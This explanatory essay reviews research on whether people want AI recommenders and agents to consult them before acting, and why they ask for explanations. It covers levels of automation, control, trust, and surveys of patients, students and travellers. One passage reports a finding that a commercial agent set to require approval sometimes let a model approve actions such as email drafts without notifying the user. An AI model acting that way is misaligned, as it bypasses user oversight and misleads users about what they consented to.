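# Whether people want AI systems to consult them before deciding, and why they ask for explanations

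## What it means for an AI system to consult and to explain

An AI recommender is a computer system that suggests an option to a person or, if the person allows it, chooses for them. Streaming services use such systems to pick films, and employers use them to sort job applications. An AI agent also carries out actions for a person, such as buying, sending, booking or deleting things. Designers of either kind of system have to decide how much of the choice stays with the person. This raises two questions that are easily confused, whether the system consults the person and whether it explains its recommendations. A system consults when it seeks the person's wishes, information or consent before the choice is final. It explains when it tells the person why it produced a particular recommendation.

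Research on these questions comes from engineers who worked on remote control in the 1970s, psychologists who study fairness, and computer scientists who run experiments online. These groups often use the same words to mean different things, so the terms need care.

### When a system can ask

Suppose a traveller has to be in London by noon on Tuesday. One train leaves at 7:20, involves a change and costs £41. Another leaves at 8:05, runs direct and costs £64. She has an assistant on her phone that can search for fares and pay with her card.

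Before it searches, the assistant can ask her whether she minds changing trains and how much she values an extra hour in bed. It can search first and then show her both trains. It can pick the 7:20 and ask whether to buy it. It can tell her that it will buy the 7:20 in ten minutes unless she objects. Or it can buy the ticket and then send her the receipt.

When an AI system asks a traveller whether to buy a ticket for the 7:20, it is making an approval request, the narrowest form of consultation. She can accept or refuse that one purchase, but she doesn't learn from the question that there is also an 8:05. If the system instead warns her ten minutes before buying, she has a veto period. If she sleeps through the warning, the system buys the ticket, whereas it would not buy one after an unanswered approval request. Sending her a receipt afterwards is not consultation, although she could still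 undo the purchase if the ticket were refundable.

The traveller can also settle some of this in advance with a standing rule, a permission for a whole kind of action: buy anything under £50, ask above that, never book first class. The system then consults her once about many later tickets, including some she has not foreseen. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 proposed permission systems for AI agents, some of which offer users a fixed menu of choices such as "Always", "Once" and "Never", like those on mobile phones.

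### Sheridan and Verplank's scale

The best-known scale for ordering such arrangements has ten levels and comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely operating underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. According to the textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, the scale was a response to people's tendency at the time to think of a system as either automated or not. The table paraphrases the version that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, with the train ticket example alongside.

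| Level | What the computer does | The train ticket |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The traveller reads the timetable and buys the ticket herself |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | It lists every train on Tuesday morning |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | It shows the 7:20 and the 8:05 |
| 4 | Suggests one option | It recommends the 7:20 and leaves the buying to her |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | It asks whether to buy the 7:20, and buys on a yes |
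| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | It buys in ten minutes unless she stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | It buys and sends the receipt |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | It buys, and she finds out if she asks |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | It buys, and sends a notice only for purchases that it classes as unusual |
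| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | It buys, and nothing she says has any effect |

Consultation about a particular ticket stops at around level 6, where silence begins to count as consent. The scale starts once there are options to show, so it has no level for asking about wishes beforehand. An assistant might question the traveller for five minutes about changes, prices and early mornings, then buy a ticket and send the receipt. That puts it at level 7, above an assistant that only sends a yes-or-no request, even though it has consulted her much more. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens partly fixed this by splitting automation into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and executing it. This makes it possible to describe a system that asks many questions at the start but none at the end.

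Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects to placing human control and computer automation on a single line, because this implies that more of one means less of the other, which he thinks is often false. He puts them on two separate axes. An airbag has high automation and low human control, since nobody has time to approve it, while playing the piano involves low automation and high control. He thinks much good design should be high in both. The ticket assistant could be too, if it compares hundreds of fares unaided while the traveller sets the criteria and can cancel. Shneiderman offers this as a framework for designers, with examples, and not as an experimental result. The ten levels do seem a poor guide to how much say a person has. According to the textbook, Sheridan and Verplank never intended them as design guidance, and Sheridan later expressed surprise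 at how seriously people had taken them.

### Consulting without explaining, and explaining without consulting

Suppose the assistant asks the traveller when she must arrive and how much she wants to spend, then shows her the 7:20 with a "Buy" button and no reason. It has consulted her but explained nothing. If it instead buys the 7:20 unprompted and then tells her it was the cheapest train that arrives before noon, she has an explanation, perhaps quite a good one, but had no part in the choice.

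Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negotiating the Shared Agency between Humans & AI in the Recommender System*, distinguish people's lack of information about how a recommender works from their lack of power over it. They planned an experiment with 500 participants and five versions of a news site. One version shows only headlines, and a second adds a notice about the site's use of personal data. The other three keep the notice and let people refuse data collection, set the proportion of headlines that the algorithm picks, or do both.

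Every version of the design that gives people power also gives them the notice, so the design cannot show what control does without information. The notice also explains little, since it lists the data the site collects but not why a given headline appeared. For forecasting models, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) distinguishes more clearly between seeing how a model works and being able to adjust its output. It asks whether seeing could substitute for adjusting or whether the two work better together.

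### Control and the feeling of control

Process control is a say in what goes into a decision, such as the information or the criteria. Outcome control is the power to change or reject the result. The traveller has process control when she tells the assistant that she would rather change trains than pay another £23. She has outcome control when she can cancel the 7:20.

The distinction comes from psychology. In *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions*, Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) trace it to 1975 work by Thibaut and Walker that separated the chance to present evidence before a decision from a say in the decision itself. Brockner and Wiesenfeld list a clear explanation of the reasons as another element of fair treatment, separate from both.

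Computer scientists have since broadened the terms "outcome control" and "process control". In *The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration*, Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) use "outcome control" to mean the ability to appeal or modify a model's prediction, which is close to the older sense. But they use "process control" to mean control over how the tool is made. In their later *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2023), users choose the input factors and the algorithms for training the model. A result about people who choose a training algorithm may not apply to people who answer a question about their wishes, even when studies of both groups use the term "process control".

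Perceived control is how far a person feels able to affect the result, whether or not they can. Wu and colleagues planned to measure it by asking participants how much they think they can influence the system. Participants have hardly any influence over the study's news site, because everyone sees the same 12 headlines. People who refuse data collection see them with a note that calls the selection random. Using the same headlines is sensible because it stops differences in the news from distorting the comparison, but it means that any rise in perceived control would not reflect a rise in actual control.

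Commercial products can have the same gap. When Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026, they set the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval" and found that it sometimes let a language model approve an action, such as creating an email draft, without notifying the user. A user who chose that setting would reasonably believe that she approved every such action herself.

### Trust and reliance

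*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the person's resulting behaviour, such as whether they follow the agent's advice.

Trust makes people more likely to rely on a system, but it doesn't determine whether they will. The traveller may trust the assistant and still check the timetable because she has a free evening, or distrust it and buy what it suggests because she is already on the platform. Lee and See list workload, self-confidence and lack of time among the other factors that affect reliance. Answers to a questionnaire about trust and records of what people did are therefore only weak evidence of each other.

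More trust or reliance is not always better. Lee and See use "calibration" for the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's abilities, and distrust is trust that falls short of them. In their examples, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours before running aground, while some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Overreliance means following a system's advice when it is wrong. If an explanation makes the traveller trust the assistant more, whether that helps depends on how often the assistant picks the right train.

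### Users and the people a system decides about

The traveller is a user because the assistant works for her. Suppose her train arrives two hours late and the railway's software rejects her refund claim. Now the railway is the user and she is a decision subject, the term *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) uses for a person about whom a system decides. Patients and job applicants are often decision subjects too, with a doctor or a recruiter as the user.

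Explanation and consultation mean different things to the person using an AI system and the person being decided about. A recruiter may want an explanation to check the software's advice before acting on it. The applicant wants one to find out what went wrong, and perhaps to challenge the decision. Yurrita and colleagues treat explanations, human oversight and contestability (the possibility of challenging a decision) as separate influences on whether the people being decided about find a process fair. For the applicant, consultation might mean a chance to add missing evidence, but hardly ever a veto over the hiring.

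Surveys often don't specify what kind of decision they are asking about. Given a statement such as "AI should explain its decisions", some respondents may picture a film recommendation and others a rejected mortgage, so the average of their answers describes neither case. Much of the older fairness research that Brockner and Wiesenfeld reviewed concerns people facing layoffs, pay freezes and arbitration hearings, so applying it to someone who asks her own phone for a train ticket requires an extra inference.

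### How researchers find out what people want

Most evidence on what people say they want, or their stated preferences, comes from agreement scales. Respondents read a statement ("The assistant should ask me before it buys a ticket") and mark a number, say from 1 for strong disagreement to 7 for strong agreement. Researchers often report the median, which is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. The median suits these scales because the step from 5 to 6 may not be as large as the step from 6 to 7. But it can hide disagreement. If 51 people out of 100 answer 6 and the other 49 answer 1, the median is 6, the same as if all 100 had answered 6.

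The larger weakness is that respondents can agree with everything. A student who rates 12 features of an AI recommender can give all 12 the top mark, and her answers won't show which feature she would give up first. Answers also depend on what the question asks about. Research that Brockner and Wiesenfeld summarise found that people's satisfaction with a result depends more on whether the outcome was fair, while their view of the institution behind it depends more on whether the procedure was fair. Their own review of 45 independent samples found that procedure matters more to people when the outcome is bad. If this pattern holds for software, a survey of travellers who have just received a good ticket would make consultation look less important than a survey of travellers stuck on a platform.

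In a forced-choice question, respondents can't favor being consulted without giving something up, because they must pick between an assistant that asks before buying and one that buys immediately. Their answers show which option they prefer but not how strongly, and only among the options the researcher thought of.

Conjoint experiments measure how strongly people want to be consulted by varying several features together. Respondents might choose between an assistant that asks before buying a ticket and saves £4 and one that buys without asking and saves £12. From many such choices, a researcher can estimate how much each feature affects the decision. If asking first makes people 10 percentage points more likely to pick an assistant, and each pound saved adds 2.5 points, then asking is worth about £4 to the average respondent, though some may value it at nothing and others at £20. (These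 figures are invented.) *Beyond algorithm aversion* (2025) used this kind of design in three experiments with 841 participants, who chose between algorithms and human decision-makers in financial and romantic matters, weighing their own say against better results. Respondents in conjoint experiments usually judge a description of being asked and don't have to answer the questions themselves.

Usage records show people's revealed preferences, meaning what they choose when the choice has effects. These records are hard to dispute but easy to misread. A traveller who read an approval request and one who tapped "yes" to dismiss it leave the same record. The records also reflect only the choices that a product offers. When Michael and Roesner tested ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode, it required approval for every action that fell under a permission policy, and they found no way to switch this off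 or approve actions in advance. Approvals recorded there therefore do not show that users wanted to be asked.

What people say about AI systems may well differ from what they choose. AIhub's *benefits and control influence the acceptance of automated decision making* (2023), a report on a study by Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, includes a researcher's remark that public debate makes algorithms sound frightening, while people in concrete situations drop their objections and look for the best opportunities and gains. The remark compares public debate with choices in a study. Showing that the same people say one thing and do another would require both a survey and a record of behaviour from one group.

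### Three views

Some hold that a system should ask people before deciding, because they want a say in decisions that affect them even when it does not improve the result. Others think the result matters more. On this view, a traveller wants a cheap ticket that gets her to London by noon with little effort, and asking her is useful only if it helps with that. A third view is that systems should ask only about choices where an answer is likely to be worth more than the interruption, and leave the rest to standing rules or the system's own judgement.

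## The case that people want to be asked first

The case for asking first starts from the idea that a decision belongs to the person who has to live with it. Part of the argument is practical, since a traveller knows whether she minds changing trains and her assistant can only ask or guess. That argument fails if the assistant guesses well enough, but people who hold the view firmly would still object. If the assistant bought exactly the ticket she would have picked, every week for a year, without asking her, they would say it had taken those decisions from her, just as a husband does when he always orders his wife's dinner, even if he always gets it right.

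*Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* (Stroud, Minteer and colleagues, 2025) quotes an American patient who wanted to make the decision before a machine did any work on them, "even if it's 100% accurate in its dealings and more accurate than humans".

If many people think like this patient, they should want a say even when it can't improve the result. They should also want it before the choice is final, and see a later appeal as a poor substitute. Survey questions rarely cover these two preferences. They cover whether people want more control, to be asked for permission, or settings they can change, and a person could want all of these simply because she expects the machine to make mistakes. So there is fairly good evidence that people want a say, but much weaker evidence about why.

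### More control, over what?

The broadest figures come from *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 5,023 US adults by the polling organisation Pew Research Center in June 2025. It found that 61% wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives, up from 55% a year earlier, while 17% were comfortable with the control they had. The "not sure" share fell from 26% to 21% over that year and the comfortable share hardly changed. It looks as though undecided people were making up their minds, mostly in favour of more control.

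About 73% of these respondents would let AI help at least a little with day-to-day tasks, though only 13% would let it help a lot. These answers could reflect a wish for help while staying in charge, or a wish for less AI, since control over how AI is used includes the power to switch it off. About two-thirds of respondents said AI should play no role in judging whether two people could fall in love, and 73% said it should play none in advising people about their faith. An AI that asked permission before helping with these matters would not satisfy them.

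Pew's newest figures cover only health care. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports on a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults. In the survey, 63% wanted more say over whether providers use AI in their care, while 21% were comfortable with the say they had. Just over half thought they had little or no say.

Only 16% of respondents said a provider had ever used AI in their care, and 46% weren't sure. Most were therefore judging an arrangement they had to imagine, including what it would be like to have a say in it, although not knowing whether AI is being used is a good reason to want to be asked.

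### Permission, notice or neither

"More say" is vague, but a poll from the previous autumn was more specific. For *Many Americans want permission before AI is used in their healthcare*, the survey company Verasight questioned 1,000 US adults between 14 and 20 November 2025. It asked them to suppose that their healthcare system used AI for clinical purposes, such as choosing treatments or diagnosing patients, and offered three answers. Of the respondents, 54.1% chose "Give permission each time before AI is used", 32.3% wanted to be notified each time but not asked for permission, and 13.5% wanted neither. The majority for permission is narrow, but its lead over half is larger than the 3.2-point margin of error.

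Verasight sponsored the poll itself. According to the University of Michigan's *AI in Healthcare*, the company invited attendees of the American Public Health Association's annual meeting to suggest questions, and a Michigan group that studies trust in health technology proposed these. The group also asked about more routine uses. For AI that takes notes or writes up a visit, 46% wanted to give permission each time, and 45% wanted to for billing or scheduling.

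The Michigan group calls this a strong preference for permission in all three cases, which overstates the result, since 46% and 45% are minorities. It also concludes that an overwhelming majority of patients expect to be informed and involved in decisions about AI, but it reaches that majority only by counting the third of respondents who said they didn't need to give permission.

The figure falls only from 54% for a diagnosis to 45% for a bill, which some defenders of asking first give less attention than it deserves.

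Patients who wanted a say only when the stakes are high would presumably not want one in the use of billing software. Perhaps the respondents regard anything done with their records as their business, or perhaps many of them chose the most protective answer on the list three times in a row.

The answers a survey offers seem to affect how many people say they want to be told about AI. In Verasight's survey, 84% of respondents wanted to give permission for AI in billing or scheduling, or at least to be told about it. Seven months later, Yam and colleagues asked in a Pew survey whether a provider should tell patients about AI that schedules appointments, and 56% said yes. For AI that makes a diagnosis, 81% did. Opinion is unlikely to have moved 28 points in that time. Verasight offered three answers, two of which involved notice, whereas Pew offered yes, no and not sure. The tasks also differed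 slightly, because Pew didn't mention billing.

Verasight's poll also made people choose between permission every time and no permission at all, with no option for patients happy to consent once, which amounts to a standing rule. In discussions that Stroud and colleagues ran, some participants wanted to consent every time AI analysed their data, but others thought one broad consent would do, or wanted a say only when their data might go to third parties. One participant "could not care less" and saw no difference from a doctor using any other computer.

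A more basic problem with using these polls to support consultation is that they measure whether people want to permit the use of AI, which is different from wanting a say in the decision. Suppose a hospital asks a man with prostate cancer whether its software may help choose his treatment. He agrees and the software recommends surgery, but nobody asks how he feels about the risk of incontinence. He has given the permission that 54% of respondents wanted, yet his preferences have had no influence on the choice. Another hospital might never mention the software but question him for half an hour about which side effects he could live with, and feed his answers into it. He would have far more influence over his treatment there, without ever consenting to the use of AI. Wanting to permit the tool is some evidence of wanting a say in the treatment, since both express a wish not to have things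 decided without you. But the evidence is indirect, because asking permission to use AI is only a small part of consulting someone.

### What students wanted from a recommender

Drzyzga (2026), in *Human and Artificial Intelligence*, comes closer to the question because he asked prospective users of an AI recommender what they would want to do with it. A network of 13 universities that offer online degrees was developing a dashboard to forecast students' progress and recommend what to do about it. The dashboard did not exist yet, so he asked about AI recommenders in general.

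The survey ran online for ten days and drew 179 valid responses, 160 of them from people studying for a bachelor's degree. Many were older than typical students, with 88 over 32. Drzyzga posted the paper in August 2026 but presented it at a conference in Jena in 2023, so the answers are at least three years old.

Students rated how much each of 12 features mattered to them, from 1 ("does not apply") to 5 ("completely applies"), and could abstain if they felt they couldn't judge. The table paraphrases the features.

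| Feature | Ratings | Median |
|---|---|---|
| **Explanation** | | |
| Which data the system uses | 175 | 4 |
| How the algorithm works | 175 | 4 |
| How the system evaluates the data | 175 | 4 |
| Which criteria led to the result | 177 | 5 |
| How far the result applies to the student, as a percentage | 174 | 4 |
| Explanations that fit the context, such as how to improve the result | 174 | 4 |
| **Control** | | |
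| Setting preferences in advance | 175 | 4 |
| Changing the result afterwards | 166 | 4 |
| Adding information that the system lacks | 169 | 4 |
| A result that agrees with the student's self-assessment | 153 | 3 |
| Asking follow-up questions, of a chatbot or a person | 174 | 4 |
| Returning to the original settings | 173 | 4 |

The medians for setting preferences and adding information give the ask-first view some support, since both features let students contribute before the system makes a recommendation. The median of 3 for agreement with one's self-assessment could mean that students wanted to give the system their views without needing it to agree, which would fit the idea of process control. But 26 students abstained on that feature, twice as many as on any other, so the wording may have confused people.

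No item covered whether the system should consult the student before deciding. The closest was setting preferences, which the student does on her own initiative, probably once, on a settings page. Follow-up questions also come from the student. A student could rate every control feature a 4 and still find it unbearable if a dashboard kept asking her things.

The ratings also varied widely, which the medians don't show. Drzyzga suggests that students may have pictured different systems, or differed in technical knowledge and past experience. These explanations are plausible, but some students may simply want control while others don't care for it, and the survey data aren't enough to distinguish between these possibilities.

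The students gave up nothing by rating a feature highly, and 11 of the 12 features have a median rating of 4 or more. Some of those ratings might be lower if setting preferences took ten minutes.

The percentages from Stroud and colleagues have the same weakness. Their 42 participants joined one of three online discussion groups in the autumn of 2022 and read short heart care scenarios involving, for example, a smartwatch that monitors heart rhythm or a stethoscope that classifies murmurs. Participants had to have seen a primary care doctor or a cardiologist in the past three years, but they didn't need to be heart patients. Twenty-eight of them (66.7%) said it was important or very important to take part in the decision to use AI in their care, and 31 (73.8%) said the same of having a provider explain how an AI result had led to a decision about their care.

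Only three more participants rated explanation as important than rated involvement as important, which is too small a gap to conclude that patients value explanation more. The participants were also volunteers from a research registry, and 34 of the 42 had at least a bachelor's degree, so they may well have been keener on involvement than most patients. The discussions are more useful than the percentages because they show what participants meant by their answers. Some wanted to decide about AI as they would about any other part of their treatment. Others wanted to hear the doctor's opinion first and then be able to veto the use of AI. A third of the participants did not rate involvement as important.

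### Options, advice and delegation

Wiesenfeld and Nov, in *Autonomy or Guidance*, compared what people want from an AI system with what they want from a human expert, using a health scenario and a finance scenario. Participants preferred to get information with a recommendation from the expert, but information alone from the AI. They consistently rejected designs that restricted their autonomy.

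This result supports the ask-first view less than it first appears. People wanted the AI to leave the decision with them and even declined its opinion, but a recommendation doesn't take the decision away. A traveller whose assistant recommends the 7:20 can still buy a ticket for the 8:05. If participants cared only about keeping the choice, they had no reason to accept a recommendation from a person and refuse one from a machine. They may have doubted the machine's judgement. The blog post *People want recommendations from human experts, but "just the facts" from AI* takes the result as a sign that people still rate chatbots below human experts, and quotes a passage in which Wiesenfeld and Nov point to research on making AI seem more human. In that research, people were much readier to follow advice from a human than from an AI, but the difference nearly vanished once the AI had human-like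 qualities, such as a friendly name and a first-person pronoun. A preference that such small changes can shift is probably not a settled conviction about who should make the decision.

An AI that lists options and stops there hasn't asked the person anything, either, and may know nothing about her wishes.

People may prefer an AI that advises them to one that acts for them. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) describes a negotiation game in which players could get AI help from an advisor, a coach or a delegate that acted on their behalf. Asked which they would want if they played again, 107 players chose the advisor, 47 the delegate and 37 the coach. The delegate had produced the highest welfare in the game, so many players seem willing to give up some welfare for control.

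The coach's ranking weakens this reading a little. The researchers had expected players to prefer the coach to the delegate because it left them more control, but it came last. Many players who chose the advisor mentioned trust and control, but they also frequently credited its effectiveness, and some its ease of use, so control seems to have been one attraction among several. Players at the extremes included one who trusted no AI bot and one who preferred that someone else make the decision.

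*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) reports that people prefer AI agents to have what it calls bounded autonomy. In their written answers, participants were willing to let AI do substantial parts of a task as long as people kept oversight, approval or the final decision. This is probably the best description of what most people say they want from an agent, but it requires less consultation than the ask-first view. An agent could satisfy it by requesting approval once at the end, without ever asking what the person wanted.

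The same study offers some support for the idea that people value deciding for its own sake. Participants who worried about losing personal fulfilment wanted less automation, and that worry doesn't depend on whether the AI makes mistakes. But those who expected to save money wanted more automation, so some people appear willing to give up a task they would like to keep in return for the savings.

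### Control by the patient or by the doctor

Strong support for "human control" in surveys can mean support for control by someone else, such as a doctor, rather than by the person answering. In *Use and Control of Artificial Intelligence in Patients Across the Medical Workflow*, Lennartz, Dratsch and colleagues (2021) surveyed 229 patients due for CT or MRI scans in Cologne in the spring of 2020. On a scale from 1 to 5, the patients gave AI diagnosis an average rating of 3.90 with a doctor's supervision and 1.64 without it.

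The researchers also asked whose diagnosis should prevail if the doctor and the AI disagreed. Of the 229 patients, 153 chose the doctor, six chose the AI and 56 were undecided. Patients could not answer that they should decide themselves. Acceptance of AI fell from 3.77 for mild conditions to 2.97 for severe ones, which suggests that people want more human involvement when more is at stake. The result doesn't show whether they want the doctor or the patient to be more involved.

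Some patients want the doctor to decide whether and when to use AI. For *Exploring Patient Participation in AI-Supported Health Care*, Arbelaez Ossa, Rost and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 outpatients at the University Hospital of Basel and 21 professionals who worked on medical AI. Several patients felt unable to take part in decisions about AI. One did not feel "intelligent enough to judge it", and another, aged 76, thought it was a matter for younger people. Most said they were more likely to trust and rely on doctors. But they felt capable of deciding for themselves whether to wear a smartwatch with AI in it.

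Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues find this deference worrying. They argue that patients had come to see AI as inevitable and too complicated for them, had lowered their expectations as a result, and might be giving away power without realising it. One patient, asked how hospitals should introduce AI, replied "Is it my right to say?" and added that nobody had asked them such questions before. The researchers acknowledge that their commitment to patient empowerment influenced how they interpreted the interviews. Their concern is still reasonable, because people who have never had a say may not think to want one, so their silence is poor evidence that they are content.

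The same caution applies to the 54% in Verasight's poll, because few of them can have had a hospital ask their permission every time it used AI. They might come to value being asked, or they might get sick of it. A better test would be to survey patients whose hospital had asked them before every scan for a year, and find out whether they thought it should continue.

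## Why people ask for explanations

Drzyzga's students gave their highest rating, a median of 5, to knowing which criteria had led to a result. They wanted reasons, but the rating doesn't measure how they would have used them. A traveller who asks her assistant why it picked the 7:20 may be checking its work, or she may have already bought the ticket and need a reason to give her employer. An answer that serves one purpose can be useless for the other.

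### Early research

People have been concerned since the 1950s about whether computers that give advice can explain their advice, according to *Assessing Demand for Transparency in Intelligent Systems Using Machine Learning* (Vorm, 2018). Medicine was an early testing ground. For instance, a program called MYCIN gave a "certainty factor" with its recommendations.

For *An analysis of physician attitudes regarding computer-based clinical consultation systems*, Teach and Shortliffe (1981) surveyed doctors about computer programs that doctors could consult in their clinical work. Earlier surveys had found that doctors supported medical computing, though one included a warning that they might be reluctant to accept it in clinical work. In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, a book chapter based on the article, Teach and Shortliffe wrote that the future of such systems depended on a better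 understanding of what doctors needed and expected.

By 2000 researchers were asking similar questions about film recommendations. In *Explaining Collaborative Filtering Recommendations*, Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl studied systems that predict a person's taste from other people's ratings. They found that a bar chart of ratings could work well as an explanation. Such a chart might persuade someone to watch a film without giving her any information about it. In *Assessing Demand for Intelligibility in Context-Aware Applications* (2009), Lim and Dey looked at which questions people want answered by software that adapts to their situation.

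Vorm asked graduate students in human–computer interaction to read about five imaginary systems, including one that recommended cancer treatments and a social network that played an embarrassing advert out loud at work. For each system, the students wrote down what they would want to ask before following or ignoring it. Together they then sorted the questions into seven kinds: the data, its uncertainty, the system's logic, its reliability, its fit to the user, its confidence and what other people had done. They also expected the important questions to depend on how critical the decision was and who was using the system.

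The students wrote their own questions, which is better than choosing from a prepared list. But people who study interfaces may ask things that most travellers wouldn't, such as how a system's confidence is measured.

### Seven uses for an answer

Vorm's students sorted their questions by subject. Sorting them by how the person plans to use the answer is more useful for working out what an explanation must contain.

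| What the traveller wants to do | Her question | What the explanation must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Check the recommendation | Is the 7:20 really the best train for me? | The criteria, and facts she can verify: it costs £41 and arrives before noon |
| Resolve a surprise | Why the 7:20, when I always go direct? | The difference between the 7:20 and the train she expected |
| Learn | How could I find a cheap fare myself? | A rule that holds beyond this ticket, such as that trains with a change usually cost less on this line |
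| Predict failures | When will it pick a bad train? | Its record and its limits, such as having no information about engineering works |
| Correct or contest | How do I get it to pick direct trains? | The fact or criterion that she would have to change |
| See how it used her data | How did it know about my meeting? | Which data it used, and where they came from |
| Justify the choice to others | What do I tell my employer? | A reason that the employer will accept, such as the company's rule on fares |

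Researchers usually write such lists themselves and ask people to rate the items, as Drzyzga did, so it is hard to know how many respondents would have thought of a given reason unprompted. Part of a survey by Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, avoids this problem. They described three AI systems to 150 people in the United States. The first could not accurately explain how it reached its output. The second could, but its reasoning might feel foreign to people. The third could too, and its designers had made it reason like a thoughtful, informed person.

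The researchers then asked respondents whether they could imagine any situation in which they would prefer the third if all three were equally accurate. Of the respondents, 86.6% said yes and described the situations in their own words. The researchers gave them no list of reasons, but their answers cover most of the table.

### Checking, and being surprised

Several of these respondents wanted explanations so they could check the AI's answers. One didn't trust any AI's output and would probably require an explanation in any scenario. Another wanted to see the reasoning when sceptical of an answer, and expected this to "strengthen my confidence in its response". But checking the reasoning could also weaken that confidence, so some people who ask for reasons may want reassurance rather than a check. A third respondent said that human-like reasoning would reduce the stress of a high-stakes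 decision the most.

Fully checking the choice of the 7:20 would mean going through every fare the assistant compared, which hardly anyone wants to do. A much shorter answer usually satisfies people, and the computer scientist Tim Miller offers a reason in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Drawing on philosophy and psychology, he argues that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else they had in mind.

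When the traveller asks "Why the 7:20?", she may be comparing it with the 8:05 or with the coach. If she has the 8:05 in mind, the assistant should tell her that the 7:20 costs £23 less and still arrives before noon. If she is thinking of the coach, it should tell her that the coach arrives at two. An assistant that guesses the wrong alternative will give her a true but unhelpful answer.

Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, tested a related idea in two experiments with 216 and 960 people. Respondents saw pairs of explanations for an online advert or a loan decision and chose one from each pair. One explanation was counterfactual, meaning it named the smallest set of changes that would have altered the decision, such as "If you had not visited these websites, you would not have seen this advert." The other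 ranked the factors that had contributed to the decision.

For adverts and for loans that the bank had granted, people preferred a simple list of the factors in favour to the counterfactual. For refused loans, they did not significantly prefer either format.

This is weaker evidence against Miller than it seems. A counterfactual does draw a contrast, but it is between seeing the advert and not seeing it, and a person looking at an advert for shoes may be wondering why she got shoes and not holidays. She could not have learned that from either format. Respondents were also answering on behalf of a fictional person, so they had no question of their own to resolve. The experiments are better evidence about which formats people like than about which question they had in mind.

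Haque, Islam and Mikalef (2025), in *To Explain Or Not To Explain*, interviewed 30 people aged 18 to 40 who used Facebook for at least two hours a day. They mostly wanted explanations when the site showed them something unfamiliar. One kept seeing groups he had never searched for. Another watched a slightly adult video and was very uncomfortable when Facebook then showed him more of them. Haque and colleagues note that the discomfort was worse in front of friends and family.

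If surprise drives requests, people should look at explanations more often when a recommendation seems wrong. For *User Needs for Explanations of Recommendations* (2023), Tran, Felfernig and colleagues built trial systems that recommended restaurants, short tours and places to live. Each of the 553 participants used one system, rated its recommendation from 1 to 5, and could click a button such as "Why this restaurant?" to see an explanation.

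For places to live, 79% of those who gave a 2 opened the explanation, compared with 60% of those who gave a 4. For restaurants the pattern was reversed, and 44% of those who gave a 1 opened it, compared with 68% of those who gave a 4. Tran and colleagues suggest that a bad recommendation matters more when the decision is important, while people choosing a restaurant don't spend time on one they dislike.

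None of these differences was statistically significant, although the account is sensible, and the paper still presents them to designers as tendencies to rely on. The researchers also dropped participants who gave inconsistent answers, such as rating a recommendation 1 or 2 and then saying they skipped the explanation because they were satisfied. Removing these people can only raise the share of dissatisfied participants who appear to have looked at the explanation. Dislike also differs from surprise, since a bargain can surprise a traveller pleasantly. The evidence linking surprise to wanting an explanation therefore comes mainly from interviews with Facebook users, whose accounts are believable but untested.

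### Learning, and knowing when the system will fail

Some of Keswani and colleagues' respondents wanted to learn to do the task themselves. One found that understanding the "why" made information easier to retain. Another compared an unexplained result to an engineering textbook that gives answers without the derivations. For these people, the recommendation matters less than learning how to reach it. A traveller who wants to learn how to choose trains gets little from being told that the 7:20 is £23 cheaper, because next month she will be choosing between other trains.

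Predicting the assistant's failures also requires information beyond one ticket, but this information is about the assistant instead of the railway. In *Assessing the Value of Transparency in Recommender Systems*, Vorm and Miller (2018; Andrew Miller, not Tim) found that some people want this information more than anything else. They gave 22 people a pack of 36 cards, each with a question a user might ask an imaginary system that recommends cancer treatments. Participants had to arrange the cards from most to least important in a fixed grid, so they couldn't give every question the highest rating, as survey respondents can.

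Statistical analysis sorted 21 of the 22 into four groups with similar priorities.

| People in the group | Question they ranked highest |
|---|---|
| 8 | Why is this recommendation the best option? |
| 5 | What factors did the system consider, and how did it weight them? |
| 5 | Under what circumstances has the system been wrong before? |
| 3 | What is the history of the system's reliability? |

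Eight of the 21 therefore belonged to groups that put the system's record first. Even a good explanation of why the system recommended a particular treatment for a particular patient would not have answered their main question. Researchers can easily miss this if they only ask survey respondents whether they want "explanations", because a respondent who wants to know how often the assistant gets trains wrong will probably say yes.

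The exercise shows that people looking at the same recommendation can want quite different things explained. It had 22 participants, so the group sizes are not a reliable guide to how common each view is among patients or anyone else. The experts in recommender systems were also unevenly spread, and made up all but one of the people in each of the two middle groups.

### Correcting and contesting

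*Notion of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Haque, Islam and Mikalef, 2023) reports on five focus groups in which 30 people aged 19 to 35 discussed recommendations for shopping, housing and films. Participants wanted a way to tell the system when its explanation was wrong. One imagined getting no suitable suggestions when looking for a house, and wanted the system to take that into account next time. Similarly, a respondent in Keswani and colleagues' study would want to see the reasoning behind a diagnosis in order to correct any wrong assumption in it.

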